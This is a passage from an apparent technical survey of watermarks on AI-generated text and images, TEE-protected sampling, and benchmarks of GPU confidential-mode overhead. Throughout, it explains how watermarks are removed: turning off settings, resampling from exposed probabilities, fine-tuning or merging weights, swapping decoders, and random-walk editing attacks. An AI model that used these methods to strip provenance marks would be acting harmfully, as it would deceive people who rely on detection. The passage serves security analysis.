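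expected value = 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − c).

In the example of "big" and "large", c is 0.5 and the expected value is 0.625. Over 200 such tokens, the values add up to 125 on average in a marked text and 100 in an unmarked one. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07, so a typical marked text scores 25 / 7.07 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations above the unmarked average. Fewer than one unmarked text in 3,000 would score that high by chance.

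| Chance c of the same token twice | Winner's expected value | Average score over 200 tokens | Tokens needed for a score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.75 | 7.1 standard deviations | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.7 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When the model is nearly certain of every token, the watermark almost disappears, which is why Google warns that it works less well on factual answers. More layers provide more evidence per token, but each layer leaves less choice of tokens for the next, so later layers add less.

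An operator can therefore weaken the watermark without changing its code. Lowering the temperature raises c. Setting top-k to 1 leaves only one candidate token, so the output carries no mark even though the watermarking code still runs. To know whether an answer is marked, a verifier has to check these settings as well as the code.

### Four places to put the step

The table compares four placements for a text watermark.

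| Where the mark comes from | What an operator must control to remove it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code on the host | The launch command or the settings of each request |
| A GPU kernel | The software that loads kernels onto the GPU |
| The weights | The weights, plus data and computing power to retrain them or another model to merge with them |
| A sampler inside a TEE that releases only finished tokens | The TEE itself, or a plaintext copy of the weights |

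SynthID's open-source version is an optional setting in code that runs on the host, so the operator needs only normal administrator access to turn it off. The watermark keys are also in the host's memory, so the operator can copy them and put the same watermark on text from another model.

The watermarking step can practically run in a GPU kernel, because the adjustment is simple arithmetic across the whole vocabulary and serving software increasingly samples on the GPU anyway. *Watermarking Large Language Models and the Generated Content* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) recommends hardware acceleration for watermarking, but for reasons of speed and energy use. On an ordinary GPU, the move adds almost no security, because the operator can have the host load a standard sampling kernel in place of the watermarking kernel.

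GPU confidential mode prevents the host from switching off the watermarking step, but whoever controls the confidential virtual machine still can. The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover kernels, so a verifier would need a measurement of the virtual machine's software that includes the watermarking kernel. An alternative is GuardAIn, the NPU prototype, in which the NPU itself checks every kernel before running the model.

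A watermark built into a model's weights has no setting to turn off. Standard software running those weights produces marked text, so an operator who wants unmarked text has to change the weights or use another model. How hard it is to remove the mark by changing the weights depends on the watermarking method, and researchers have tested several.

In the fourth placement, the weights, the watermark keys and the sampler are all in one TEE. GPU confidential mode protects data on the CPU and the GPU, so the sampler could run on either chip.

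The TEE must not release the model's scores, because an operator who has them can choose the next token without the watermark. This rules out returning the probabilities of possible tokens, an option that commercial services commonly offer. A caller could use them to avoid the watermark by requesting one token, ignoring it, drawing another from the probabilities, adding that to the prompt and repeating. But those probabilities also help customers detect a substituted model, as Cai and colleagues found, so a service may have to choose between helping customers identify its model and protecting its watermark.

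An operator with access to a detector could also evade detection by requesting an answer many times and keeping one that scores low. In the one-layer example with 200 tokens, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would miss about one marked text in nine. More layers or a longer text would make these misses much rarer. Google lets developers keep their detector private, offer it through an online interface or publish it. Keeping it private gives an operator the least help.

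### Edits after the text leaves the TEE

Even a perfect sampler can't stop the host from editing the finished text. A few changed words can reverse its meaning while leaving most of the watermark in place, so the detector would attribute a false statement to the model.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, address this by embedding two signals in every token, using the same tournament method with separate keys. The robust signal's seed depends only on the previous token, so changing a word affects little of the signal around it. The fragile signal's seed depends on all the preceding text, so the same change disrupts that signal in every later token.

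In one example, changing nine words turned a positive 200-token passage negative. The robust watermark's score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63 standard deviations, while the fragile watermark's score fell from 9.63 to −0.78. A detector with both keys could show that the text came from the model and that someone had altered it. In tests, the method improved tamper detection by more than 66 percentage points over the best single watermark. The method depends on the robust watermark surviving, so a thorough rewrite could remove the evidence of tampering too.

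### Prototypes that mark content inside a TEE

Prototypes that run an AI watermark inside a TEE seem to be rare. Zhang and Koushanfar discuss TEEs as a way to protect the model from theft and tampering, which is a different purpose from running a watermark. The closest examples come from 3D printing and photography.

*Secure Information Embedding in Forensic 3D Fingerprinting* (2024) presents SIDE, a prototype that hides identifying bits in the thickness of a printed object's layers. It prints a segment as one layer 3x millimetres thick to store a 1, or as two layers of x and 2x millimetres to store a 0. The TEE contains the code that cuts the object into layers and plans the printer's movements, as well as the printer's firmware. The user's software supplies a 3D model but never receives the printing instructions, so it can't remove the bits. Anyone who had those instructions could print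 the object without the mark, just as anyone who had a language model's scores could generate text without the watermark.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a similar design for cameras. The image travels encrypted to a TEE, which processes it, attaches a signed C2PA record and releases only the finished file. Ordinary software on the camera can never access an unsigned original, although someone can still remove the record later.

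Neither design has to handle a multi-gigabyte model, an accelerator, or a sampling step for every token. PAL*M and ENCLAVEX handle the first two, running Llama-3.1-8B in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, and SynthID's code is available to add to such a machine. The engineering looks manageable, but a convincing prototype would also have to show that no setting, debugging function or log file reveals the scores.

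### Watermarks in image generators

Many watermarks for AI-generated images are added in a separate final step, in which a trained network adds a faint pattern to the finished pixels. Cloudflare's *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) gives Google's SynthID and Meta's Video Seal as examples of watermarks based on such networks. An operator who controls the program around the model can save the image before the watermark is added.

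The software can also put the watermark in the random numbers that make up Stable Diffusion's starting noise. In a method Cloudflare describes, the software uses a secret key to generate a random-looking code, which determines whether each number is positive or negative. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the code in the signs of its numbers.

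Cloudflare tried this reversal on 1,000 prompts and recovered an average of 82% of the signs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An error-correcting code can tolerate some wrong signs, which also gives the watermark some resistance to later editing. However, the image software uses ordinary random noise by default, so an operator can remove the watermark by leaving out the code that replaces that noise.

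Stable Signature puts the watermark in the model. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a network called the decoder converts into pixels. Stable Signature trains the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a chosen signature. There is no separate watermarking step to skip, but the operator can replace the decoder with an unmarked one, such as Stable Diffusion's original, which anyone can download.

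Retraining can remove marks from image models too. In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) watermarked existing generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Adding the watermark took less than an hour, while earlier methods took more than a month of GPU time. The marks could withstand attackers who could only request pictures. Attackers who had the weights needed just 200 unmarked images, about 0.3% of the original training set, to remove the marks with negligible loss of quality. These results don't measure how well Stable Signature would hold up.

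A TEE could protect any of these methods if it contained the whole process and released only finished, watermarked pixels. On a laptop, it would have to include the NPU as well as the processor.

### Why the weights have to stay secret

A TEE can enforce rules only on the computation inside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a TEE makes records of a computation harder to falsify but doesn't stop developers from using other software that lacks the guarantees. So if the sampler adds the watermark, anyone with a plaintext copy of the weights can run them on an ordinary GPU and get unmarked text of the same quality.

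Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, make the same point about published models. A watermark in the sampler changes the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. A user who has the weights can compute the original probabilities and draw from those instead.

A tamper-resistant watermark in the sampler therefore needs three protections together.

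| Missing protection | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| Confidential weights | Copy the weights and run them elsewhere without the watermark |
| Measured watermarking code and settings | Load the weights into a protected program that leaves the watermark out |
| Secret watermark keys | Edit a text until its score looks normal, or forge the mark on other text |

Key release can connect these protections if it covers the watermark keys and the program's settings as well as the weights. The developer could still approve a program that doesn't add a watermark, so outsiders who don't trust the developer would also need to inspect the program.

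These protections cover only one model, so an operator can still answer with another. Gloaguen and colleagues warned that people who want unmarked text can avoid a watermarked service by using an open model of similar quality. Protecting the sampler is most useful when the secret model is clearly better than the freely available ones. For models that anyone can download, the remaining option is to put the watermark in the weights.

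### How developers put a mark in open weights

One common method for putting a watermark in a model's weights is distillation, in which the developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the original's watermarked probabilities. Software watermarks the original by using a secret key and the preceding text to select part of the vocabulary as a green list, then adding a small amount δ to the score of every green token. A detector with the key counts how many tokens in a text are green.

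Other methods edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of them, and its detector checks whether a text fits those changes. Unremovable adds a fixed random amount to each token's final score. It is named for a proof that the watermark can't be removed, which holds only under certain assumptions. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that in practice the method adds a component that popular open models don't normally have, so a user can simply disable it.

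Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid this weakness by changing the last layer that the model already has. This layer multiplies the model's internal state h by a matrix U to get the token scores. The developer publishes U + ΔW instead, so the scores become

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh.

The extra term ΔWh favours different green lists in different contexts. Bakshi and colleagues designed ΔW to favour similar lists for text with similar meanings, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. After another language model had paraphrased the marked text, the detector still found 91% of the samples from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B.

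The developer has to keep the original U secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to recover the watermark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

An attacker could erase the last layer and train a new one. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens of text. The resulting model had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and a figure this high means the output was very poor. But attackers can also weaken the mark through ordinary fine-tuning, without erasing the whole layer.

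### Quantization, merging and fine-tuning

People often quantize open models (store their weights in fewer bits) to save memory, merge them by averaging their weights to combine skills, or fine-tune them for a particular subject. Any of these changes could accidentally remove a watermark.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well watermarks in Llama-2-7B survived. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector found when it wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts. Each test used 100 texts of 200 tokens, so small differences may be due to chance.

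| Change to the weights | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4 format) | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization did little harm, because it is designed to keep the new weights close to the old ones. The same should hold for the compressed models that people run on laptops and phones. Full fine-tuning on web text removed most of the signal. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights in place. After 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was still 95% or higher for all three methods. The same amount of LoRA fine-tuning on web text cut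 detection to 52% for the distilled green list and 62% for Unremovable.

OpenStamp did better but shows a similar pattern. Its detection rate stayed at 100% after quantization to 4 or 8 bits, again with 1% false positives. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the detector found all the marked news-style texts but only 70% of the model's answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to chatbots, which mostly answer instructions.

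Merging is a growing problem because it takes little compute and no training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, merging the watermarked model in equal parts with the unmarked original cut GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%.

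Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark to survive such merges. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the marked weights θ with the original weights θ₀:

θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

with a random α between 0.1 and 1. They then adjusted θ so that the mixture would produce marked text. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, compared with ordinary distillation.

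Fine-tuning remained a serious weakness. The detector found about 98% of marked texts before fine-tuning. Afterward, its detection rate averaged 15–25% for texts on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% for texts on other subjects. Merging the fine-tuned models recovered some of the watermark, but a user who wants to remove the watermark has no reason to merge them.

More watermark training helps a mark survive fine-tuning somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a mark into GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 63% of marked texts, compared with 47% after the usual training, with 1% false positives. The improvement required more than 200 times as much training text, and it may not carry over to larger models.

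A mark in the weights is therefore useful against people who run a model as they downloaded it or compress it to save memory, but much weaker against people willing to fine-tune it.

Hardware can remove this weakness on a particular machine by refusing to load altered weights. If the weights contain the watermark, a signed record with their hash, such as PAL*M's, shows that marked weights produced the answer. The verifier then doesn't need separate evidence that a watermarking step ran, though the sampling settings can still affect how strong the mark is. This would help a customer or regulator who asks for such a record, but it wouldn't affect copies of an open model that people fine-tune and run on their own computers.

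## What protection costs in speed

Signing a record of an answer and protecting a watermark both require running the model in confidential mode, which slows it down. If the slowdown is large, operators have a reason to leave the mode off, which would leave customers with no attestation to check. Published measurements range from almost no slowdown to a loss of more than half of a model's throughput. The serving software accounts for much of that range.

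### One server with protection on and off

In the most tightly controlled comparison, from June 2026, Asad and Grunseid used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran every test twice with the same disks and model files, changing only the GPU's confidential-mode setting and whether Intel's TDX protected the virtual machine. They restarted the server between runs because earlier work could leave a GPU in a bad state. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

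| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one GPU, no overlap between steps | 1.7–2.8% less output |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, SGLang serving software as shipped | 34–39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, patched SGLang | Under 1% less output at most settings |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), four GPUs, patched | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, patched | 2.8% and 3.6% less output in two sessions |
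| Training in 16-bit numbers, eight GPUs | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training in 8-bit numbers, eight GPUs | 24% more time per step |

Asad and Grunseid put the loss of speed at 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for stock software and 10–13% for training. The training figure excludes the 8-bit test, and they recommend 16-bit numbers for protected training.

The 1–3% figure also depends on long answers. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at a time, MiniMax on eight GPUs lost 14.4% of its speed when answers had 256 tokens and 1.1% when they had 2,048. Reading the prompt sends a lot of encrypted data between the GPUs, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. A service that mostly gives short answers should plan for the higher figure.

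The figures of 39% and under 1% come from two different models, one nine times as large as the other. A larger model takes longer to compute each token, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage. But the patches seem to account for most of the drop. In a separate test, they cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

### Commands, copies and traffic between GPUs

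Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a protected B300, a later Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of the unprotected speed. The slowdown comes from data that has to cross an encrypted channel.

Protection adds a delay to each command. In Asad and Grunseid's test, submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 microseconds more. This delay is the same for large and small kernels, so programs that launch many short kernels slow down the most. The delay rose to about 31 microseconds per launch when eight GPUs shared one protected group, so Asad and Grunseid treat 12 as a minimum. Verma and Drean measured a similar increase on B300s, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds.

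Copies between host and GPU have a fixed part and a part that grows with size:

copy time ≈ setup time + bytes / rate.

Asad and Grunseid measured a setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds and a transfer rate of about 10 GB/s, compared with about 50 GB/s on an unprotected machine. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight therefore takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the GPU instead of a third of a second. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because only one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. But Yin and Wang raised the total rate on an RTX PRO 6000 from about 5 to 35 GB/s by opening 24 CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU.

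Slow copying matters mainly when a model loads, and even then the choice of loading software can affect the time more. With protection on, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with their own. The 34-fold slowdown in their abstract therefore compares two loaders, not protected and unprotected loading. At 10 GB/s, the model's 63 GB would cross the link in about six seconds. Checking a model's identity can also take longer than moving it. PAL*M took about 27 seconds to hash weights that the encrypted link could carry in 1.5 seconds.

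The third slowdown is in traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that with protection on, NVLink lost 11–18% of its bandwidth on B200s, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a 10% loss for all-reduce, which adds up partial results from every GPU, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16% loss.

They attribute this slowdown to encryption, but Verma and Drean's results suggest that encryption is only part of the cause. Confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s and 9–13 microseconds between H200s, even though the links between H200s aren't encrypted. Verma and Drean suspect extra bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Blackwell also loses multicast, a shortcut in which the NVLink switch does the adding itself, because the switch is outside Blackwell's protected area and can't read the data.

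### Why a tiny copy can idle the GPU

The slowdown with stock software comes largely from the copy that returns each new token to the host. Without protection, the host requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the host program must wait for the copy to finish. The copy is only a few bytes, but the GPU has no work while the host waits. In Asad and Grunseid's Qwen3-8B test with 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

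The main patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so the scheduler can keep running. NVIDIA tested it in SGLang, as did Asad and Grunseid. Verma and Drean report that NVIDIA's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, also moves the waiting to a separate thread.

### A decode step with 181 submissions

To isolate the overhead of commands, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program, without serving software, that imitates a 36-layer language model answering eight requests at once. Each decode step contains about 181 submissions, which the host can send one at a time or record as a single CUDA graph and replay.

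| How the host submits the step | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

The protected step took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when commands were submitted separately, but 1.04 times as long when they were recorded in a graph. Recording the graph removed about 98% of the gap, which is strong evidence that sending commands one by one causes the slowdown.

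The 12-microsecond price explains only part of it:

181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs, and 2,172 / 3,714 ≈ 58%.

Asad and Grunseid don't account for the remaining 1,540 microseconds or so, though they write that the experiment "establishes the full mechanism". To explain the whole gap, each submission would have to take about 20.5 microseconds longer. This is close to the 18.6 microseconds that Verma and Drean found on B300s, so the delay may be longer in a realistic sequence of kernels than in an isolated test, but nobody has checked this.

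Real serving software falls between the two rows. vLLM splits its graphs at every attention layer, so the host still submits many pieces. With Qwen3.5-9B serving eight requests at once, protection reduced vLLM's throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a 33% loss. Each step produces eight tokens, so step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds per submission, the extra 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 190 submissions, close to the 185 that Asad and Grunseid report for vLLM. They derived their number from the slowdown, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. With graphs switched off, the loss rose to 48%.

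Graphs also add work at start-up, when the software has to run the model in a recording mode to capture them (*Foundry*, 2026).

These delays also affect where a watermark should run. None of the speed studies included a watermark, so these are rough estimates from their figures. A watermark on the GPU adds no submissions if it is inside the recorded graph, and about 12 microseconds per kernel if it is outside. A watermark on the CPU needs the score of every token in the vocabulary, which must be copied from the GPU. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so at four bytes per score, 64 simultaneous requests produce 33 MB per step. Copying that at 10 GB/s takes 3.3 milliseconds, while a whole step of the Nemotron model with 64 requests took about 22 milliseconds. A CPU watermark would therefore add little delay for a few users but would noticeably slow a busy server.

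### A disagreement about launches and copies

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small data copies. When they ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 concurrent requests, protection reduced output throughput by 26%. A profiler recorded 1,138 of these copies, each taking 1,389 microseconds, compared with 32 without protection. The delays accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 extra seconds. Yin and Wang ruled out kernel launches as the cause because running without CUDA graphs slowed the protected and unprotected versions equally.

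Two other teams found the opposite. Asad and Grunseid lost more speed without graphs, and Verma and Drean saw 25–35 percentage points of additional overhead. Yin and Wang's own experiments also fit their explanation poorly. Combining some of the copies or reusing memory for them recovered at most 1 of the 8.7 milliseconds lost per token. A profiler counts time spent waiting inside a call as well as time spent working, so the copies may have been where the program waited rather than the reason it was slow.

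Changing the schedule worked much better. Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlap between steps, which is a single launch setting.

| Scheduling in vLLM | Unprotected | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

When steps ran one at a time, protection slowed the server by about 1%. But running them this way also slows an unprotected server, so the best protected result was still 9% below the best unprotected one. Much of the disagreement over these percentages is about which baseline to use.

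Yin and Wang then tried moving the wait to a separate thread. With 512 requests at once, protected output rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The change therefore closed about half the gap, not up to 92% of it as claimed in the abstract; 92% is the protected server's share of the unprotected speed. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, but a version for the H200 also gave a 6–7% improvement.

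### Why other studies report different losses

On the older H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single GPU from Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they divide the difference by the protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as most studies do, gives for Mistral

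(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) / 1,458.65 ≈ 15.0%,

and 17.5% for Qwen.

They also found that users waited 22–28% longer for the first token, but they measured this on an overloaded server. The Mistral test sent ten requests per second to a machine that could finish about one and a half. Even without protection, the average wait was 280 seconds, nearly all of it in the queue. Any slowdown from protection also makes the queue clear more slowly, so the result is weak evidence of the delay on a server with normal traffic.

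In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of only 4–8% on an H100. They ran Llama2 7B in vLLM 0.8.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor. Wang, Waqas and Smith used a different processor, cloud, model and load in their H100 study. They didn't profile the causes of the slowdown or name their serving software, so it isn't known which difference matters most. Newer software may be one reason the results differ. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that overlapping steps in vLLM made an unprotected server 10% faster but a protected one no faster, which widened the gap between them.

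Most of Chrapek and colleagues' study concerns models that run entirely on Intel processors. On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by 5–6% and TDX by 6–11%. With two processors, TDX reduced it by 12–24%, because data moving between them needs encryption and the drivers placed memory badly. The GPU was much faster overall, but for small batches a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, and their costs became equal only at about 128 requests. Running a small model on the CPU also simplifies the identity check, since a verifier needs only the processor's attestation and doesn't have to trust a GPU's closed firmware.

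Schambach and colleagues report a much larger throughput overhead of 35–63% for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. Their prompts and answers had only 128 tokens each, which left little computation to hide the fixed delays. They probably divided the lost throughput by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed, because the 35% overhead comes with a 35% increase in the time between tokens. If so, protection reduced throughput by about 26–39%. They used TensorRT-LLM 0.17. Verma and Drean used a much later version, with NVIDIA's changes for confidential mode, and found that the time between tokens grew by as little as 1%.

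With standard vLLM, Verma and Drean found much larger losses. On eight B300s running Kimi K2.6, the time between tokens rose by 118% for a single user and by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, roughly tripled the overhead on a single GPU, to about 70%. Yin and Wang also found that protection slowed GLM-4.7-Flash on one B300 by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42, with the largest slowdown in a single stream of requests that relied heavily on speculative decoding. In Verma and Drean's training tests, throughput fell by 18–32%. The larger losses came with LoRA, which does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination.

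NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs with a patched version of SGLang. Protection reduced performance by 1.0–7.5%, and only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA claims in its headline. NVIDIA also left an SGLang memory option off in the baseline, so the loss might be larger compared with a fully tuned unprotected server.

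### Who ran the tests

| Study | Organisation and interest | Hardware | Reported cost, as a loss of throughput unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential AI, which works on confidential computing for AI | B200 | 1–3% tuned, 34–39% stock |
| Verma and Drean | Tinfoil, which sells private inference | B300, H200 | 1–118% more time between tokens |
| Yin and Wang | Phala, which promotes confidential computing for AI | B300, RTX PRO 6000, H200 | On the B300, 1–28% for five models and slowdowns of up to 2.42 times for two others |
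| NVIDIA | Sells the GPUs | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Anonym, Mozilla's advertising subsidiary | H100 | 15–17.5%, recalculated |
| Chrapek and colleagues | ETH Zurich, with funding and hardware from Intel | H100, Intel Xeon | 4–8% on the GPU |
| Schambach and colleagues | TU Dresden, the security company Scontain and the cloud provider STACKIT | H200 | About 26–39%, recalculated |

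Several of these organisations benefit if customers believe that protection has little effect on speed. They still published large slowdowns for ordinary software, which makes those figures more credible. Their marketing can be more favourable than their data. For example, Phala announced Yin and Wang's results, which include slowdowns of up to 2.42 times, in a post called *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

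### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

Schambach and colleagues timed attestation of the processor and GPU together at 1.16 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same server, so there was no network delay, and it skipped the check of the processor's signed report because the hardware was pre-production. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or to pass attestation. A delay of a second or two matters little for a service that attests only at start-up.

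Very large models may also need several servers, and none of these studies measured a model spread across more than one. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to go through the CPU, which requires slow encrypted copying. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for this route, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. The studies also don't cover NVIDIA's Rubin racks, which NVIDIA claims offer "performance comparable to unencrypted models".

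The results don't apply to phones or NPUs, which have different processors, memory and protections. The best evidence for those devices is still measurements from individual prototypes such as TZ-LLM, FlexServe and GuardAIn.

None of the benchmarks tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume the security guarantee holds and measure only the performance overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks signatures on a machine's start-up software, turned off.

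## What proofs and formal models establish

Researchers who run speed tests assume the protection works. Others have examined parts of it by specifying exactly what an attacker can do and proving what follows. Such a proof holds against every attacker who fits that description, including ones nobody has thought of, but not against an attacker who can do more.

### Why no watermark survives a determined editor

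Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly damaging the text or picture. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

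The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to disguise a watermarked essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade. The attack is a random walk:

1. Start with the watermarked output and note its quality.
2. Make a small random change, such as replacing a few words.
3. Keep the change if the quality is at least as high as at the start. Otherwise, undo it and try another.
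4. Repeat until the result no longer depends on the starting point.

The number of kept changes this takes is the mixing time t. If each change preserves quality with probability p, the attacker needs a number of attempts proportional to t / p. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of unmarked outputs, the attack succeeds with probability of about

(1 − f) / 2.

For f = 10%, that is 45%. The formula divides by two because this version of the theorem covers only starting texts of at least median quality. A fuller version comes close to 1 − f.

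The attack works because the changes don't depend on the watermark's secret key. After enough of them, the output is effectively a random choice from all the good responses, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key, access to the detector, or knowledge of which watermarking method the developer used.

A TEE can therefore guarantee only that the watermark is in the text when the text leaves the device, not that it stays there. Hiding the key and the sampler doesn't prevent the attack, which uses neither.

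### How realistic the assumptions are

Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a response is no harder than writing one, so a model good enough to write the text can also grade it. The assumption about small changes fails when only one answer is acceptable, as with the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. But a watermark can't mark that answer either, because watermarking requires more than one good answer to choose from.

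The mixing time, t, is a bigger uncertainty. The theorem expresses the amount of work the attack requires in terms of t but doesn't establish how large t is for real text. It could be very large for a long document.

The attack was also tested on 200-token news articles written by Llama-2-7B. A weaker model replaced short passages, and another small model checked the quality. GPT-4 then compared the original and edited texts on a scale where −1 means a strong preference for the original and +1 means a strong preference for the edited version.

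| Watermark | Detection score before | Detection score after | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the preceding text | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Fixed green list (Unigram) | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which keeps the model's word probabilities unchanged on average | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags text only if it scores at least about 1.645, so the average edited text would pass as unmarked. The quality check was essential because when the weaker model wrote whole articles on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 cases.

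These results show that the attack can work in practice, but they don't measure the mixing time, because the researchers ran the attack only until the average score was low enough. The preference figures include only successful attacks, and the tests didn't cover SynthID. For images, repainting 100 small squares hid the Stable Signature watermark from a typical detector, with a slight loss of quality. The researchers call that result preliminary because the repainting model was nearly as good as the watermarked one.

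Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weak watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of edits. These can help keep AI-generated text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation harder, and trace exact copies. Hardware could help by ensuring that the many people who copy a text without editing it carefully always pass on the mark.

### What "unremovable" means for published weights

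Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, accept that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any watermark. They ask instead what happens if the attacker doesn't know exactly what the unmarked model looked like. Their method is the one called Unremovable in the earlier tests of open-weight watermarks. It adds random numbers to the biases, which are fixed amounts that the model's last layer adds to each token's score:

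w_marked = w + Δ,

where w is the list of original biases and Δ is a list of random numbers with standard deviation ε. The developer keeps Δ secret. To check a text, the detector adds up the values of Δ for all the different tokens in it. Tokens with positive values appear more often in marked text, so the total is higher.

The proof assumes that an attacker who sees w_marked knows only that w is somewhere around it, with every direction equally likely. Removing the mark means moving back towards w. In a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, almost any direction the attacker picks is nearly at right angles to the correct one, so the attacker has to move very far to make much progress. This takes the model far from the original and ruins its quality.

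For a vocabulary of n tokens, adding the mark moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. Removing it requires moving them a distance of at least the order of εn / √(log n). With 50,000 tokens, the distance needed to remove the mark is roughly 60 times the distance needed to add it, ignoring constant factors.

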